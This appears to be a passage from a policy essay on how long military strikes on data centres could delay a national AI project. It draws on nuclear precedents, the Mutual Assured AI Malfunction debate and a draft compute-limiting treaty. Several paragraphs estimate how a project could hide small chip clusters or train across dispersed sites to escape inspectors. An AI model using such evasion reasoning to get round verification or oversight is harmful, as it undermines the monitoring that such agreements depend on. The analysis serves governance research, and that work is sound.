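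Chips would be much harder to stigmatise than reactors. Reactor builders have few customers and know what each one is buying, whereas Nvidia's chips go to thousands of businesses, and the same chip can train a frontier model or select which advertisements to show. A project whose facilities were bombed could also use chips that other companies already own.

Losing chips would cause a lasting delay only if something prevented their replacement, such as export controls, damaged factories or further attacks. China is more exposed to this risk than the United States because it relies heavily on foreign chips. If the countries that make and rent out chips refused to help China, the same strike might delay a Chinese project by years and an American one by months.

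### Whether the state wants the goal more

After the Osirak raid, Saddam Hussein wanted a weapon that would deter Israel. *Darya Dolzikova comments on US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, warns that the 2025 strikes might similarly lead Iran to conclude that only a nuclear weapon would keep the United States from attacking again.

An AI project may not offer the same protection as nuclear weapons, so fear of attack alone might be a weaker reason to rebuild it. But data centres also earn money, so their owners would want to replace them even if the government had no military use for them. Nobody had a comparable commercial reason to rebuild Syria's Al Kibar reactor.

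A strike could also turn a commercial project into a national one. A government that had been unwilling to pay for data centres or take chips from other companies might then do both. In the model of strikes on national computing power, giving one developer nine-tenths of the surviving chips almost eliminated the delay. The government's reaction could therefore affect the length of the delay more than the number of chips destroyed does.

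Officials who already feared losing control of the AI might instead treat the strike as a reason to negotiate, especially if the attacker offered to limit its own project. Braut-Hegghammer argues that attacks may backfire unless the attacker also addresses the target's security fears. She notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya all approached the United States at some point with offers to trade nuclear capabilities for better relations. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance between AI powers instead of threats of preventive war.

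### Whether it can rebuild unseen

In 1991, the United States and its allies missed many Iraqi nuclear sites because they didn't know about them. An attack can make this problem worse. In *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, Dumbacher argues that the war on Iran will encourage other states with nuclear ambitions to conceal their work. A satellite image in her article shows new structures over damaged areas at Isfahan in January 2026. The caption calls this repair and reconstruction, although the IAEA said in October that it had identified no repairs at the damaged facilities. Such structures can also hide salvage work or protect a site, so the image doesn't show whether Iran was rebuilding.

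The largest AI campuses are easy to see, but a smaller one might not attract attention. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips would need about 28 megawatts, similar to an ordinary large factory. Running at 40% of their rated speed, these chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is roughly 80 times the estimate for training DeepSeek-R1, though far less than a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips could do.

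AI work is also easier to disguise than uranium enrichment, because a project could hide its activity without hiding the building. Inspectors who find thousands of centrifuges in a secret hall have good reason to suspect a weapons programme. If they find thousands of chips in a commercial data centre, they still have to learn who is using them and for what.

Secrecy would slow the project down, however. The project might have to divide its chips among small sites, avoid the best-known suppliers and keep some of its researchers from talking to one another. These precautions could delay it even if the attacker never found the new sites.

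### Whether the attacker or inspectors stay

In Iraq, bombing and inspections reinforced each other. In January 1993, American cruise missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah that the Gulf War had left largely intact. Fuhrmann says the strike was meant to punish Iraq for failing to cooperate fully with inspectors, and that it significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. Inspectors can find what bombs have missed, and the threat of more bombing gives a state a reason to admit inspectors.

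An attacker without inspectors has to keep watching and may have to strike again. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute expected Iran to rebuild in disguised or deeply buried sites, which might require years of further strikes and covert action. Dumbacher doubts that the United States could sustain such a campaign, because the war was already unpopular and weapons might run short. Braut-Hegghammer doesn't consider repeated strikes a lasting solution either. Yet the United States has bombed Iran several times since the April 2026 truce, so an attacker can persist for at least some months against a much weaker enemy.

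Repeated strikes on a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the risk of nuclear war might deter China from attacking American data centres even once. In a long campaign, China would have to take that risk with each attack. Force alone is therefore most likely to hold back weak states, which are the least likely to have a frontier AI project.

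### Whether rivals keep advancing

A bombed AI project would benefit from advances elsewhere, because methods spread between developers, whereas Iraq got no closer to a bomb when other countries improved theirs. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. After about 25 months, a project left with a tenth of its chips could do as much as it could before the strike, without replacing any of them. To prevent this, the attacker would have to slow research at other developers too, perhaps including its own.

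The attacker might still get what it wanted. If it feared coming second, it might use the delay of about two years to build superintelligence first, and the rival's later recovery might no longer matter. If it feared instead that anyone who built superintelligence could lose control of it, the strike would have delayed that danger by about two years.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that once AI carries out all AI research without human help, a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming one. Even a six-month delay just before that point could therefore change which country gains the lead. If progress remained gradual, the same delay might make little difference.

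### The argument over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

How fast a project can recover also affects whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney argue that owners can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere and spread it over several sites. Attackers therefore can't be confident of stopping a project, and rivals may not take their threats seriously.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* reaches a similar conclusion. Developers can restore the last good copy of a model, and an attack is unlikely to reach all the hardware they could use. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. The essay mentions war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going. Its author had not seen a game in which sabotage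 or even missile strikes stopped AI development, but admits the sample is small.

Delay alone might not deter a state that expects superintelligence to bring it global dominance. MIRI concludes that the attacker would probably have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which would make a wider war more likely.

Another problem, raised by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a state has little reason to give in to the threat. Giving in means losing its project, which is about what it would lose if the rival carried out the threat. This objection is stronger if the delay would be short. If the rival demands a three-year halt but a strike would delay the project by only six months, the state would finish sooner by ignoring the demand, though it would also have to consider the cost of new data centres and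 the danger of war.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to start a war over advanced AI. One possible motive is to deny a rival the advantages of the technology. That motive should be weaker if the rival could recover within months, unless those months were enough for the attacker to win the race.

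Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the rival continues its project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research even if nobody attacks. The threat may also discourage the state from using the most dangerous methods, such as handing all AI research over to AI. If the state fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate, other states learn something about its intentions.

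Protecting a data centre could delay a project more than a strike would. If building underground takes three to five times as long, a data centre that normally takes two years would take four to eight years longer. But a state that expected to recover quickly from a strike would have no reason to accept such a delay. If it thinks a strike has a 50% chance of happening and would delay it by eight months, then, counting time alone, it should accept at most four months of delay for complete protection. It would do better to spread out its chips and keep distant backups. The threat of strikes can therefore cause a long delay only if the state fears a long campaign, a wider war or some other loss besides the time needed to recover.

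A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defended the proposal suggested that states might keep their computing power concentrated so that each side's projects stayed vulnerable. This could preserve the threat of strikes even if distributed training improved, but each side would have to trust that the other had no hidden chips.

In a later solo essay, Delaney gives about a 25% chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage the project effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are personal judgements, and the result depends on treating them as largely independent. He thinks that whether the restraint lasts for years depends on each side's ability to verify what the other is doing.

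### What an agreement could add

Hendrycks and Khoja think mutual threats could lead to such verification, because states won't accept inspections without a strong reason. But *Military strikes won't keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state. Diplomacy will* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that combining military threats with diplomacy makes a nuclear disarmament agreement less likely. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections in 1991, but only after losing a war. Imposing such terms on the United States or China would be riskier.

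Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the estimated total for DeepSeek-R1. Members would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track chip production, and members would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.

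| Measure | Way of recovering that it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | Buying new chips unnoticed | Chips sold before the records began, or outside the coalition |
| Monitoring of groups above 16 H100s | Building or renting a large cluster | Small groups of chips |
| Limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run | Resuming or repeating a frontier training run | Running a finished model |
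| Inspections | Rebuilding at known or suspected sites | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Restrictions on research | Finding ways to need fewer chips | Methods already published or remembered |

Sales records would be especially useful after a strike, because inspectors could use them to work out how many chips are missing. Suppose the records show that a project had 500,000 H100s. Inspectors find 280,000 in working order and identify the remains of 140,000. The other 80,000 may be under the rubble or in a secret building. That gap is serious, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 on no more than that many chips. The missing chips would matter less over time, because chips wear out and newer ones are faster.

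On their own, sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such groups could do it together in 18 days if they lost no time to communication, so a project might try to link many small sites over the internet. But with the best-known method, each site has to hold a full checkpoint, and sixteen H100s only have enough memory for a model with about 90 billion weights. Some recent models have a trillion or more.

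The project could run a much larger model than it could train. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte when stored at one byte per weight, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. If the weights of a dangerous model survived the strike, the limit on clusters might restrict how many copies the project could run, but the project could still run one in secret. The treaty would therefore work much better if it came into force before anyone had trained such a model.

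Research is the hardest activity to control. If the computing needed for a capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Barnett's results also suggest that developers could find many new methods with very few chips, so limits on clusters would not stop all such research. Inspectors would have to learn about it from the people involved. It would be easier for them to search a company's laboratory than to find out what a few former employees were doing at home.

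The invented project shows how much these restrictions could lengthen a delay. The strike left it with 20,000 of its 100,000 chips, but it finished only 4.7 months late because it soon rented and bought more. If an agreement had prevented it from getting more chips but let it continue with the surviving ones, its remaining work would have taken 60 months instead of 12, a delay of four years. If its methods had also improved threefold a year, and it had been able to apply each improvement immediately, the delay would have been about one year. A ban on the training run itself would have stopped the project for as long as members enforced the ban.

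Such an agreement would have to take effect quickly, because the invented project needed only four months to find chips to rent. Negotiators who began after the strike would probably be too late to stop it from renting them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* suggests that states set their limits much earlier, at the stage of making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, because both are easier to monitor than progress in AI research. Members would then already have inspectors and sales records in place if a strike happened. The draft treaty also assumes that the United States and China would lead the coalition together, which would be much harder if one of them had just bombed the other.
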